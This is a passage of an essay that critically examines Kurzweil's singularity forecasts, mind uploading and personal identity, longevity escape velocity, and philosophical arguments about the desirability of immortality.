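The two kinds of growth are easy to confuse. Kurzweil had said that the whole twentieth century achieved only as much progress as twenty years would at the rate of 2000, and that the same amount would next take fourteen years and then seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, extends this pattern and considers the result absurd. If each period is half as long as the one before, the periods starting in 2000 add up to 28 years, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil claimed, the successive periods are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These periods shrink more and more slowly, so progress never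 becomes infinite.

Exponential and logistic growth are much harder to tell apart in practice. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years, while another starts at 1 with almost the same growth rate but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 64 | 60.2 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 |

After eight years the difference is about 1.5 percent, which is smaller than the error in most historical statistics. A researcher with only those eight years of data couldn't tell which curve the growth followed, and a ceiling of a million would fit the data just as well.

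### Milestones that lead up to the present

Kurzweil's 2005 book also charts turning points from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened. With both axes logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line, and the intervals shrink towards the present.

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out, so he extended the line to the previous month. The extended line implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart (Washington Monthly, *The Singularity*, 2005).

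Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in "The Singularity Is Always Near" that the explosion seems to be just ahead from any point on such a curve. A chronicler in 1500 might list events that happened 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before her time. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line leading up to 1500 on Kurzweil's kind of chart. To produce this pattern, she only needs to remember recent events better than distant ones.

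In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the charts showed only that evolution and technology had sped up. He called Drum's extension invalid because a line cannot be extended this way on a logarithmic time axis. He added that a forecast needs a linear time axis and some reason to think that new technologies will be available to continue the trend, so by his own account the milestone charts do not supply a date.

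The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of events. Kurzweil had marked mammals, primates and humans as successive advances, but a zoologist could divide the ancestry of the cow in the same way and produce a similar trend ending in cattle. Kurzweil argued that the trend appears in fifteen lists from different sources, so he could not have created it through his own choice of events.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected those lists for his own work. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admitted that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One had reached him without dates, which he filled in, and another consisted of his own guesses. Even independent compilers share a bias toward recent events if they all live in the present. Modis wondered whether this bias had created an illusion of acceleration after a woman told him that Facebook belonged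 on the list because it was as important as the internet.

He nevertheless used the lists to make forecasts. He assumed that the major turning points are equally important, and that an event's importance is the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. An event followed by another after fifty years therefore brings twice as much change as one followed by another after a century. He then fitted two curves to the amount of change per milestone. The first was exponential, so the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant ratio and the milestones converge on a finite calendar date, much as in hyperbolic growth. It put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The second was bell-shaped, like the growth rate of a logistic quantity, and put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078.

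In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis revisited his forecasts twenty years after making them. By his reckoning, milestones should have appeared on the exponential curve in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he said that none had. Someone who counted the smartphone or gene editing as milestones would disagree.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, fourteen years after the exponential forecast (2009) and ten years before the logistic one (2033). He fitted a new bell-shaped curve to the milestones since the domestication of fire. Based on this curve, Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, suggests that complexity may now be at its peak and expects the next milestone around 2050. But the gaps between his last six milestones are 287, 103,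 46, 46 and 28 years, and the most recent gap is the shortest of all. The peak of the fitted curve lies just beyond the last point he could measure, so the decline is entirely extrapolated.

### Looking for the ceiling

Modis's general objection, made in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), is that real growth never stays exponential, because every exponential phase is part of some S-curve. Kurzweil agreed about individual technologies but expected new ones to keep taking over. Modis replied that the small S-curves are steps in a larger S-curve, which flattens too. Kurzweil accepted that this would happen in the very long run, so the two mainly disagreed about how high the limit is. Kurzweil thought the physical limits on computation were more than a century away.

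Modis tried to estimate the ceiling from the "knee" of the curve, where growth seems to take off. He pointed out that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent take-off moves when the chart's vertical scale changes. But Kurzweil had written that many technologies were approaching their knees, and Modis took this to mean the point at which growth begins to affect society seriously. He noted that a rabbit can still eat a tree seedling less than a tenth of its full height, and from examples such as oil production he concluded that growth reaches this point at 7 to 13 percent of its final level. The ceiling would then be at most fourteen times as high as the knee, which is far too low for a singularity.

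The argument does not work for computers. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors, and personal computers were already changing office work. Intel's Poulson processor, the newest on Modis's chart, had about 3 billion. Modis expected at most an eightfold increase from the 2012 level, and he constrained his S-curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. Nvidia's Blackwell, a graphics processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon. It is a different kind of chip, but it has far more than eight times as many transistors as Poulson.

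His forecast for the internet was also too low. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent within ten years, before a second wave of growth. Growth did not pause, and by 2022 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

The physicist Jonathan Huebner used historical records to argue that innovation was already slowing. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) compared a model of unlimited exponential progress with one in which technology has an economic limit. He measured innovation by counting listed events in the history of science and technology relative to world population, and by American patents per head. The model with a limit fitted the data better. He estimated that innovation had peaked in 1873, that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit, and that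 it would reach 95 percent in 2038.

Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting* that the main list contained about 7,200 innovations since the end of the Dark Ages, and that patents per head peaked in 1915, halved by 1985 and recovered to three-quarters of the peak by 1999. One would not expect this recovery from a technology close to exhaustion.

Patents are also a doubtful measure, because patent law changed a great deal over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out. The same article reports a finding by Woodley in Huebner's favour, that Huebner's figures correlate at 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. This suggests that compilers tend to choose similar events, but not that the events measure innovation. Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprint of a New Scientist report, quotes a critic who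 called Huebner's list arbitrary. The complaint is fair, though it applies equally to the lists behind Kurzweil's charts. In the same report, Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas of nanotechnology, proposed tracking particular capabilities, such as transport speed and the cost of computation, and said that some had grown exponentially and some had not.

Huebner also divided the number of innovations by world population, which more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005. The number of innovations per year could therefore have tripled while the rate per head fell. The speed of technological change depends on the total, though a lower rate per head may still be a bad sign for research.

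### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*. Their reason for expecting a slowdown did not depend on fitting a curve. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

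Their argument about understanding is the best known, and Kling quotes its central passage in *The Complexity Brake*. Allen and Greaves argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they typically need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. They called this the complexity brake and didn't think that duplicating a brain would avoid it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird, in which an engineer with a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would still have to learn how the parts work together in flight.

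Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which describe the predictable overall result of many unpredictable small events. Allen and Greaves had also written that evolution shaped every brain structure precisely for a particular purpose. Kurzweil answered, as he had answered Lanier, that the genome is too small to specify every structure separately.

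The comparison with thermodynamics is weak. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but Kurzweil's derivation assumes that discoveries do not get harder, which Allen and Greaves denied. His argument from the genome was stronger, although a short set of genetic instructions can still be very hard to work out from the brain it produces.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, questioned whether anybody had to understand the brain, arguing that researchers can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. But the neural networks that learned to write software did not depend on a theory of the brain, and their developers still cannot fully explain how the networks produce their answers. The complexity brake may be real in neuroscience and yet have had little effect on AI,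 because the developers took the third route, which Allen and Greaves had expected to be slow.

### The infinite population of 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation for world population in the journal *Science*:

N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The equation is very nearly a hyperbola, and it fitted population estimates covering about two thousand years. On 13 November 2026 the denominator becomes zero and the predicted population becomes infinite.

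| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Growth had to depart from the equation eventually, but nobody could tell from the fit when or why. The percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then declined as people had fewer children, although the world had not run out of food or space. Modis attributes this mainly to rising living standards, which gave people other things they would rather do.

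*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* finds the same shape in Kurzweil's milestones. It fits a simple hyperbola to the series that Kurzweil took from Modis. The fit is extremely close, and the curve reaches infinity around 2029. The article treats that date as a probable turning point after which change will slow down. The population figures are a reason not to expect infinite change in 2029, but they cannot show that change will slow down then.

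S-curves have the same problem. When Modis fitted one to world population from the time of Christ to 2000, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, around the year 2700. His S-curve for the period since 1950 reaches about 9 billion by 2040, when it is close to levelling off. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 200, far more than the uncertainty of up to 75 percent that Modis gave for the larger one can explain.

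A close fit to past data therefore proves neither that growth will continue nor that it will soon reach a ceiling. Forecasting either requires knowing what causes the growth and whether that cause will last, as Kurzweil more or less admitted in his answer to Kelly. The critics showed that his curves did not prove his predicted dates, but they did not find a limit that would keep machines below human ability.

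Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had scorned Kurzweil's forecasts. He believed that machines could in principle equal human minds, but thought this was probably centuries away. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that his belief in that timescale had collapsed and that AI might soon leave people far behind. He had watched programs such as ChatGPT do things he had not expected to see in his lifetime.

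## Can death be engineered away?

Kurzweil expected exponential technological progress to let people escape death in two ways. Medicine would repair the body faster than it wears out, and later people would move their minds into computers. Repair alone would not make anybody immortal. A young adult in a rich country has very roughly a one in a thousand chance of dying each year, so someone who stayed that healthy forever would live about a thousand years on average before an accident or infection killed them. Kurzweil proposed backing up the mind to protect against accidents, but a backup helps the victim only if the person restored from it is the same person who died.

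### Patternism

Kurzweil bases his argument for patternism on the turnover of matter in the body. The body replaces most of its molecules within months or years, but the person remains. He compares this to water flowing past rocks in a stream, where the pattern lasts although the water keeps moving. He concludes that a person is a pattern that could continue in another material.

The turnover of the body's molecules shows that people can survive without keeping particular ones. It doesn't show that preserving the pattern is enough, because a person might be a living animal, and animals survive the same turnover. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Olson describes the hope that people could escape exhaustion, disease and ageing by ceasing to be biological. He thinks that people are animals, and that an animal cannot stop being biological and continue to exist.

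Kurzweil also argues by small steps, using a story that Hauskeller retells in *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (2012). A man called Jack gets cochlear implants, then implants that improve his vision and memory. His friends are impressed, but he has the same sense of humour and silly grin, so he is still Jack. Finally he has his whole brain scanned and replaced with electronics. If every earlier step left Jack alive, Kurzweil sees no reason why the last one should kill him, or why doing everything at once would matter.

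### Chalmers on three ways to upload

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, separates three procedures:

- In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model.
- In gradual uploading, tiny machines attach themselves to neurons, learn how each one behaves and take its place, until no neurons are left.
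- In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records the brain in enough detail without harming it. Chalmers saw no such scanner on the horizon.

Chalmers then asks whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be him. He is a functionalist about consciousness, and he argues from the case where neurons are replaced gradually. If consciousness disappeared during the process, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, finds the fading easier to imagine. He says people with Alzheimer's disease tend to notice they have lost a skill only when they fail at something. Someone whose implants did every task perfectly would never fail, and so might never notice the loss. In Chalmers's scenario, the person would report no change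 whether or not there was one, so their report couldn't settle whether consciousness had faded.

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not keep him alive. Having the same organisation is therefore not enough to make two beings the same person.

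His argument that a person would not survive destructive uploading begins with a case in which a machine uploads Dave without damaging him, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the one who owns Dave's house.

1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in non-destructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
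3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The thought behind the second premise is that destroying Dave's brain does nothing to DigiDave, and so can hardly turn him into Dave.

In Chalmers's argument for survival, one percent of Dave's brain is replaced each month for a hundred months. It is hard to believe that any one month's replacement kills him. If none does, the person at the end is Dave, because identity carries over from each month to the next. Chalmers then shortens the process from years to hours, minutes and seconds. Instant replacement is the limit of this series, and if Dave survives the version that takes seconds, he would seem to survive the instant one too.

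These arguments have opposite conclusions, so at least one of them is unsound. Arguments from small steps can mislead, as in the paradox of the heap, and a critic can say that Dave survives a little less each month. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be killing everybody slowly. He thinks a pessimist does better to accept gradual uploading and reject the instant kind, on the grounds that the person survives because of the intermediate stages. Chalmers is fairly confident that a person survives gradual uploading. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before trying it.

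Philosophers are divided. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight percent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent towards calling it death. In a 2020 follow-up survey about uploading, more than half answered death and a little over a quarter answered survival.

### Two uploads from one scan

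If a technician loads Dave's scan into two machines, both uploads have Dave's pattern. If having the pattern makes someone Dave, both uploads are Dave and therefore the same person. But they can't be the same person, because the technician could delete one while the other went on talking. At least one of them is therefore not Dave. Since both came from the same file in the same way, there is no reason to favour either, and it is natural to conclude that neither is Dave.

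This difficulty refutes patternism in its plain form. Kurzweil admitted in 2005 that it would be hard to regard a copy as him while he still existed.

A patternist could add the condition that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided there is no tie. A lone upload in Leeds would then be Dave. But the same upload would not be Dave if a technician in Osaka had made a second, identical one, even though this would have had no effect on the upload in Leeds. Many philosophers find this unacceptable.

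A patternist could instead say that a person is like a novel. Two copies of *Ulysses* are two objects but one novel, and the novel survives if somebody burns one copy. On this view, Dave survives wherever his pattern runs, and deleting the Leeds upload kills nobody, although that upload would probably object to being deleted.

### Parfit's reductionism

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called himself a reductionist about persons. He meant that a person's existence over time consists in a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no further fact, such as a soul, that makes them that person's. Unlike Kurzweil, he did not say that a person is a pattern of information.

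Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a patient's brain and putting each half into a new body. Both people wake up with the patient's memories and plans. By the reasoning about Leeds and Osaka, the patient cannot be identical with both. Yet if only one half had survived, we would say the patient had lived, and Parfit thought a double success could hardly count as a failure. He concluded that survival matters because later people will remember your life, carry out your intentions and share your character because of how you were, not because any of them will be identical with you. This relation can hold with two people at once.

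On this view, someone nervous about uploading has no deep fact about identity to lose. Once we know everything about the scan, the machine and the upload's experiences, we have nothing left to discover about whether the upload is really Dave. Parfit compared such questions to asking whether a club that closed and later reopened with the same name and rules is the same club, which we can settle by deciding what to call it, without further investigation.

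But on Parfit's view, ordinary survival involves no such deep fact either. He thought that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, and he accepted that ordinary survival is therefore about as bad as being destroyed and replicated. Kurzweil's readers presumably hope to be there themselves in the year 3000. On Parfit's view, a chain of memories and intentions could connect them to someone alive then, but the direct links weaken with time, so that person may remember nothing of the twenty-first century and want nothing that they want now. Parfit said that believing this made his own death seem less bad, but the belief also weakens the reason for buying an upload.

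Parfit also assumed that the replica would be conscious. His argument gives no comfort to anybody who doubts that.

### Hauskeller, Pigliucci and Schneider

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects that the comparison with a novel leaves out the reader. Two people absorbed in the same page could have exactly the same thoughts and still be two people. He concludes that a self is not the contents of a mind, and that only those contents can be copied. Functionalists can reply that reading is also something a brain does, so a complete copy would include a reader. That answers the suggestion that the upload would have no self, but the copy's reader would still be a second reader, which is enough for Hauskeller's objection in Jack's case.

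He also attacks the argument by small steps. Water at 20 degrees stays liquid if you cool it by one degree, but if you keep doing this it suddenly freezes. The self might likewise survive many implants and then vanish at a critical point. A functionalist would ask what the change consists in. Anyone can see and feel that ice differs from water, whereas by hypothesis the new parts of Jack's brain do exactly what the old ones did. Hauskeller is more convincing about the story as Kurzweil tells it. Jack's last step is a scan, which copies him, while the earlier ones left most of him in place. Chalmers's neuron-by-neuron version has no such step. (As for Jack's silly grin, Hauskeller points out that it must have gone with the face.)

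*Mind uploading* (Pigliucci, 2014) was a direct reply to Chalmers. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Massimo Pigliucci doubted that anyone could build a working equivalent of the brain in another material. Like Searle, he warned against mistaking a simulation for the real thing, and he added that neurons have to grow, form synapses and respond to chemical signals, which only some chemistries allow. Functionalists can answer the warning about simulation as they answered Searle, and they can agree that silicon neurons might not work. Pigliucci calls whether they would work an empirical question, and not knowing how to build something doesn't prove that it's impossible.

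On identity, Pigliucci says that if a non-destructive upload is only a copy of you, a destructive upload is a copy plus a suicide. The commentary points out that Chalmers had already given this argument, and that Pigliucci ignores gradual uploading, the case Chalmers relied on.

In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider objects to the idea that a mind is software. She argues that a program is abstract, like an equation, so it has no location and causes nothing, whereas your mind has a location and makes your arm move. At most, a mind is something that runs a program, and we need to know what that thing is before we can say whether it would survive a move to other hardware. Schneider also thinks that a person, like other concrete things, must follow a continuous path through space and time, and that sending a file from a scanner to a computer breaks that path.

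A functionalist can accept the point about software without much loss by saying that a mind is a running process. It is harder to say whether that process has to follow an unbroken path. *Killed by bad philosophy*, an essay in favour of uploading, gives the example of an operation in which surgeons cool a patient's brain until all patterned activity between the neurons stops, for up to an hour. Patients wake up, and everyone treats them as the same people. So a mind can stop and restart. But the brain stays on the table throughout, and Schneider could say that the brain's path is the one that matters. The operation is evidence against the view that a pause in consciousness is fatal, but it doesn't show whether a person could survive as a copy.

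### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar doubts that anyone will have settled these questions by the time uploading becomes available, and asks what a sensible person would do in the meantime. He calls his answer Searle's Wager. He developed it in his book *Humanity's End* and later debated it with Neil Levy in the journal *AI and Society*, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014).

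Suppose that uploading destroys your brain. You wake up smarter and free of disease if Kurzweil is right, but if Searle is right, you die and are replaced by a machine that says it feels well but has no thoughts. If you refuse to upload, you live whoever is right, with whatever improvements medicine can make to a biological brain.

Agar gives no figures for these outcomes, but invented ones show how the wager works. Let the life you keep by refusing be worth 100 units to you, a successful upload 120, and an upload that is not you nothing. Success then gains you 20 and failure costs you 100. If p is your credence that the upload would not be you, the expected change from uploading is

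20(1 − p) − 100p = 20 − 120p

This is positive only when p, the chance of failure, is below one in six (about 17 percent), so it makes sense to refuse if you think the chance is higher.

Agar imagines someone who is 80 percent sure that computers can think. She might defend that view in a seminar, but he says her remaining 20 percent of doubt makes uploading irrational. With the payoffs above, she would expect to lose 4 units. But if a successful upload gained her more than 25, she should accept, so Agar has to show that the gain is fairly small. He compares two lottery tickets, a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million. Their average payouts are equal, but most people prefer the first ticket because a million already buys most of what they want. He thinks a long and healthy life with a moderately improved brain would similarly satisfy most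 of people's desires. He also suspects that a vastly enhanced mind might stop caring about its children.

The risks of failure also compound. Someone might be 90 percent sure that the upload would be conscious and 90 percent sure that, if conscious, it would be her. She is then only 81 percent sure of surviving, which is not enough given these payoffs.

Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might entail death cannot guide action, because too many actions might. This defeats Agar's claim, made at one point, that any doubt at all makes uploading irrational, but it doesn't defeat the calculation. People cross roads because the risk of dying is tiny, and few would cross a road where one in six pedestrians died.

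The calculation is very different for someone who is about to die anyway. If refusing means a few more weeks in hospital, worth perhaps 2 units, uploading is better whenever 120(1 − p) is more than 2, which is true unless p is above 98 percent. Leaving aside the price and the effect on her family, a dying person should therefore take the offer even if she thinks it will almost certainly fail. Agar accepts this exception but expects it to apply to few people, because he thinks medicine will defeat ageing before engineers learn to upload anyone.

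### What would a copy have to contain?

Destructive uploading depends on copying a brain without first understanding it, a plan the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum examines in *Everything and More* (2022). The obvious thing to copy is the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In 2014, Anders Sandberg, a leading supporter of the idea, estimated a 50 percent chance of whole brain emulation by 2064.

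Mandelbaum objects that a wiring map leaves out much of what controls a mind. Serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals change how neurons behave, and can switch a whole circuit on or off. Drugs can put people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without altering any connections. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, such chemicals can affect every neuron and synapse. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, and decades later they still could not say what most of the connections are for.

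| Nervous system | Size | Recorded | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (1986) | 302 neurons | Wiring | Activity, chemical signals outside the synapses |
| Fruit fly brain (2024) | 139,255 neurons, over 50 million synapses | Wiring, with each neuron's main transmitter inferred from images | Activity, electrical connections, most modulating chemicals |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (2025) | Over 200,000 cells, about half a billion synapses | Wiring, and the activity of about 75,000 neurons | Most of the chemistry, the rest of the brain |
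| Human brain | About 86 billion neurons | Small samples only | Nearly everything |

The FlyWire consortium's map of the fruit fly brain gave supporters their best evidence so far. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the wiring and inferred neurotransmitters to build a computer model of the brain, treating every neuron as the same simple device that adds up its inputs and fires. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts, and most of the predictions they could check agreed with experiments. So a wiring map without much chemistry can reproduce some behaviour. But the model did not represent hunger, which affects how a real fly responds to sugar.

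An experiment on worms favours Mandelbaum. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the neurons of living *C. elegans* one at a time and recorded which others responded. The results often differed from what the wiring map predicted, partly because neurons also signal with chemicals released outside the synapses. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

Supporters can answer that an emulation may include chemistry. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom allowed for this in 2008 when they listed levels of detail down to proteins. Mandelbaum's point is that if the processes that matter occur below the level of neurons, engineers need far more data and understanding, and the plan loses the advantage that made it attractive. If consciousness depends on biology itself, as some theorists think, no amount of data will help. He doesn't claim to know that either of these conditions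 is true.

He adds that an upload without moods or desires might not do anything, in which case a million of them would not produce superintelligence. Language models weaken this argument, since they do a lot of work on request though nobody has shown that they want anything.

### Escape velocity and the evidence on ageing

Longevity escape velocity is the supposed point at which medicine adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. In *The Singularity is Nearer* and in talks since, Kurzweil has given dates for it between 2029 and the early 2030s, at least for people who are diligent about their health.

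An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years, a rise of about 9 percent a year. For a person's risk to stay level as she ages, the death rate at each age would have to fall by about 8 percent every year. If that improvement continued, a 60-year-old woman with a 1 percent yearly risk could expect to live about another hundred years. In rich countries, death rates among older people have usually fallen by one or two percent a year.

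The demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) checked national death records for signs that gains in life expectancy were accelerating. Their paper in *Nature Aging* covered 1990 to 2019 in Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Hong Kong and the United States (listed in InsideHook's *Have We Reached Peak Human Life Expectancy?*). They defined radical life extension as a gain of 0.3 years in life expectancy at birth per calendar year, which is much slower than escape velocity. Life expectancy rose by an average of about six and a half years over the period, or 0.22 a year, and the gains were slowing overall.

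Part of the reason is that medicine has already made its easiest gains. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* notes that the early increases came mostly from lower mortality between infancy and middle adulthood. Saving a baby adds about eighty years of life, but saving a ninety-year-old woman adds perhaps four or five before she dies of something else.

In the places studied, 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys born in 2019 can expect to reach 100, according to a summary from Taiwan's National Immigration Agency. Olshansky's team concluded that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15 percent for women and 5 percent for men "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed", according to the abstract quoted by the American Federation for Aging Research. They also calculated that, under radical life extension, about 6 percent of Japanese women would live to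 150. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky said he hoped readers would see that this was ridiculous. The geneticist Jan Vijg, who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that the study's approach and conclusion "make perfect sense".

Longevity advocates seized on the word "unless". Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* concedes in its title that progress is too slow, but calls it foolish to bet against a breakthrough in the next seventy-five years. The paper itself is optimistic about research on slowing ageing. The advocates have a point, because the death records from 1990 to 2019 cover people who had no treatment for ageing, so they can't show what such a treatment would do. Olshansky was less guarded in ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more,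 researcher says*, saying "we have to recognize there's a limit". His data show a slowdown, which may or may not be due to a limit. But they do count against Kurzweil's dates, because by 2019 the trend was moving away from escape velocity, and those dates left little more than a decade for it to reverse.

Human trials of treatments for ageing have so far shown only small effects. In a Swiss analysis of 777 older people, published in 2025, those who took omega-3 oils for three years aged about three months less than the others on several chemical measures of biological age, which may not track length of life. In PEARL, a trial of the drug rapamycin published the same year, healthy adults took weekly doses for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce abdominal fat, the main outcome, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. Studies in mice have found much larger effects, with rapamycin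 and the cancer drug trametinib together lengthening life by around 30 percent. In January 2026 the company Life Biosciences received permission for the first human trial of partial reprogramming, which tries to return old cells to a younger state. The trial will mainly test safety in people with damaged optic nerves.

Slow progress on ageing also changes Agar's advice. He told healthy people to refuse uploading because he expected escape velocity to come first. If uploading came first, many candidates would be old and ill, and for them the wager favours accepting. People who die before either arrives can at most pay to have their brains frozen, and as Chalmers says, nobody knows whether a frozen brain keeps enough information to rebuild the person.

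## Are death and suffering technical faults?

Olshansky's death records cast doubt on whether medicine will soon outpace ageing, and the puzzle of the two uploads casts doubt on whether a backup would save anyone. Other critics would object even if both technologies worked perfectly, because they think Kurzweil has misunderstood what death and suffering are.

Kurzweil treats ageing and misery roughly as technical faults that engineers could remove while leaving everything good about human life in place. His critics answer that people would lose something valuable along with death and suffering, or that much suffering has causes that repairing the body won't remove.

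### Elina Makropulos and the boredom of living forever

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known argument against immortality in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life when she was 42. Three hundred years later she has not aged, but everything bores her and she has grown cold towards other people. She refuses another dose and dies.

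Williams thought that almost anyone would end up like her. His argument depends on a distinction between two sorts of desire. A person wants water if she is going to stay alive, but she doesn't stay alive in order to drink water. Wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up is different, because it gives her a reason to be there. Williams called desires of this sort categorical. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct the argument in roughly these steps:

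1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy every categorical desire she has or lose interest in it.
2. She will then either have none left or have acquired new ones.
3. With none left, she will be intolerably bored.
4. With entirely new ones, her character will be so different that her present self has no reason to look forward to that life.
5. So there is a point beyond which she has no reason now to want to go on living.

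To support the fourth step, they describe a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty happy years, but she would hate the sports she now likes, lose touch with her closest friends and work on projects that seem bizarre to her today. Many people would hesitate to take the treatment.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in a 1994 paper that later appeared in Polish as *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (Fischer, 2016). He agrees that some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone afraid of heights may climb Mount Whitney to prove that she can, feel deeply satisfied, and never want to climb it again. But Fischer argues that other pleasures are repeatable. He describes André, a gourmet who stayed three extra days in a small Swiss town to eat its perfectly cooked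 goose liver every evening. Anybody would soon be disgusted by lobster three times a day, but an immortal could space her pleasures out and mix them with friendship, work and love.

He also accuses Williams of a double standard. Williams wanted an endless life to contain something that would make boredom unthinkable at every moment, but nobody demands this of an eighty-year life, and plenty of good lives contain long stretches of boredom.

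Shelly Kagan, whom Pereira and Timmerman quote, imagines a museum visitor who has seen billions of works of art and finds that new ones no longer engage him. The worry is fair, because we can infer little about the ten-thousandth year from a lifetime of André's dinners. But the example doesn't establish Williams's claim that boredom is inevitable. Christopher Belshaw suggests that forgetting would help, because a twentieth *Hamlet* is boring only to someone who remembers the other nineteen. An upload with a perfect memory would lose this protection against boredom.

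About thirty years after his first paper, Fischer endorsed a related distinction from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. An activity with a goal can lose its appeal once someone reaches the goal, but some activities without one, such as going for walks, can stay compelling indefinitely.

Williams's point about changed character seems to apply to too many cases. David Benatar points out that small children have hardly any of the desires they will have as adults, yet they have every reason to grow up. The changes also come gradually, unlike those in McMahan's case, and Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the overlapping threads of a rope. But Marya Schechtman had already argued that people can lose themselves slowly as well as quickly, and someone who foresaw that she would drift into fanaticism over four centuries might reasonably object. A lot depends on how the changes happen.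 Fischer thinks he could value a future in which he changed by reflecting on his experience, but not one in which somebody had brainwashed him.

Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, in which a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing immortality is also a gamble, because it may forfeit an endless amount of good. Accepting it seems much less frightening if one can choose to die later. Elina could, and a patient on longevity treatment could likewise stop at 342 without having to decide at 42. An upload might not have that choice if the company running it kept restoring it.

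### Deadlines and dragons

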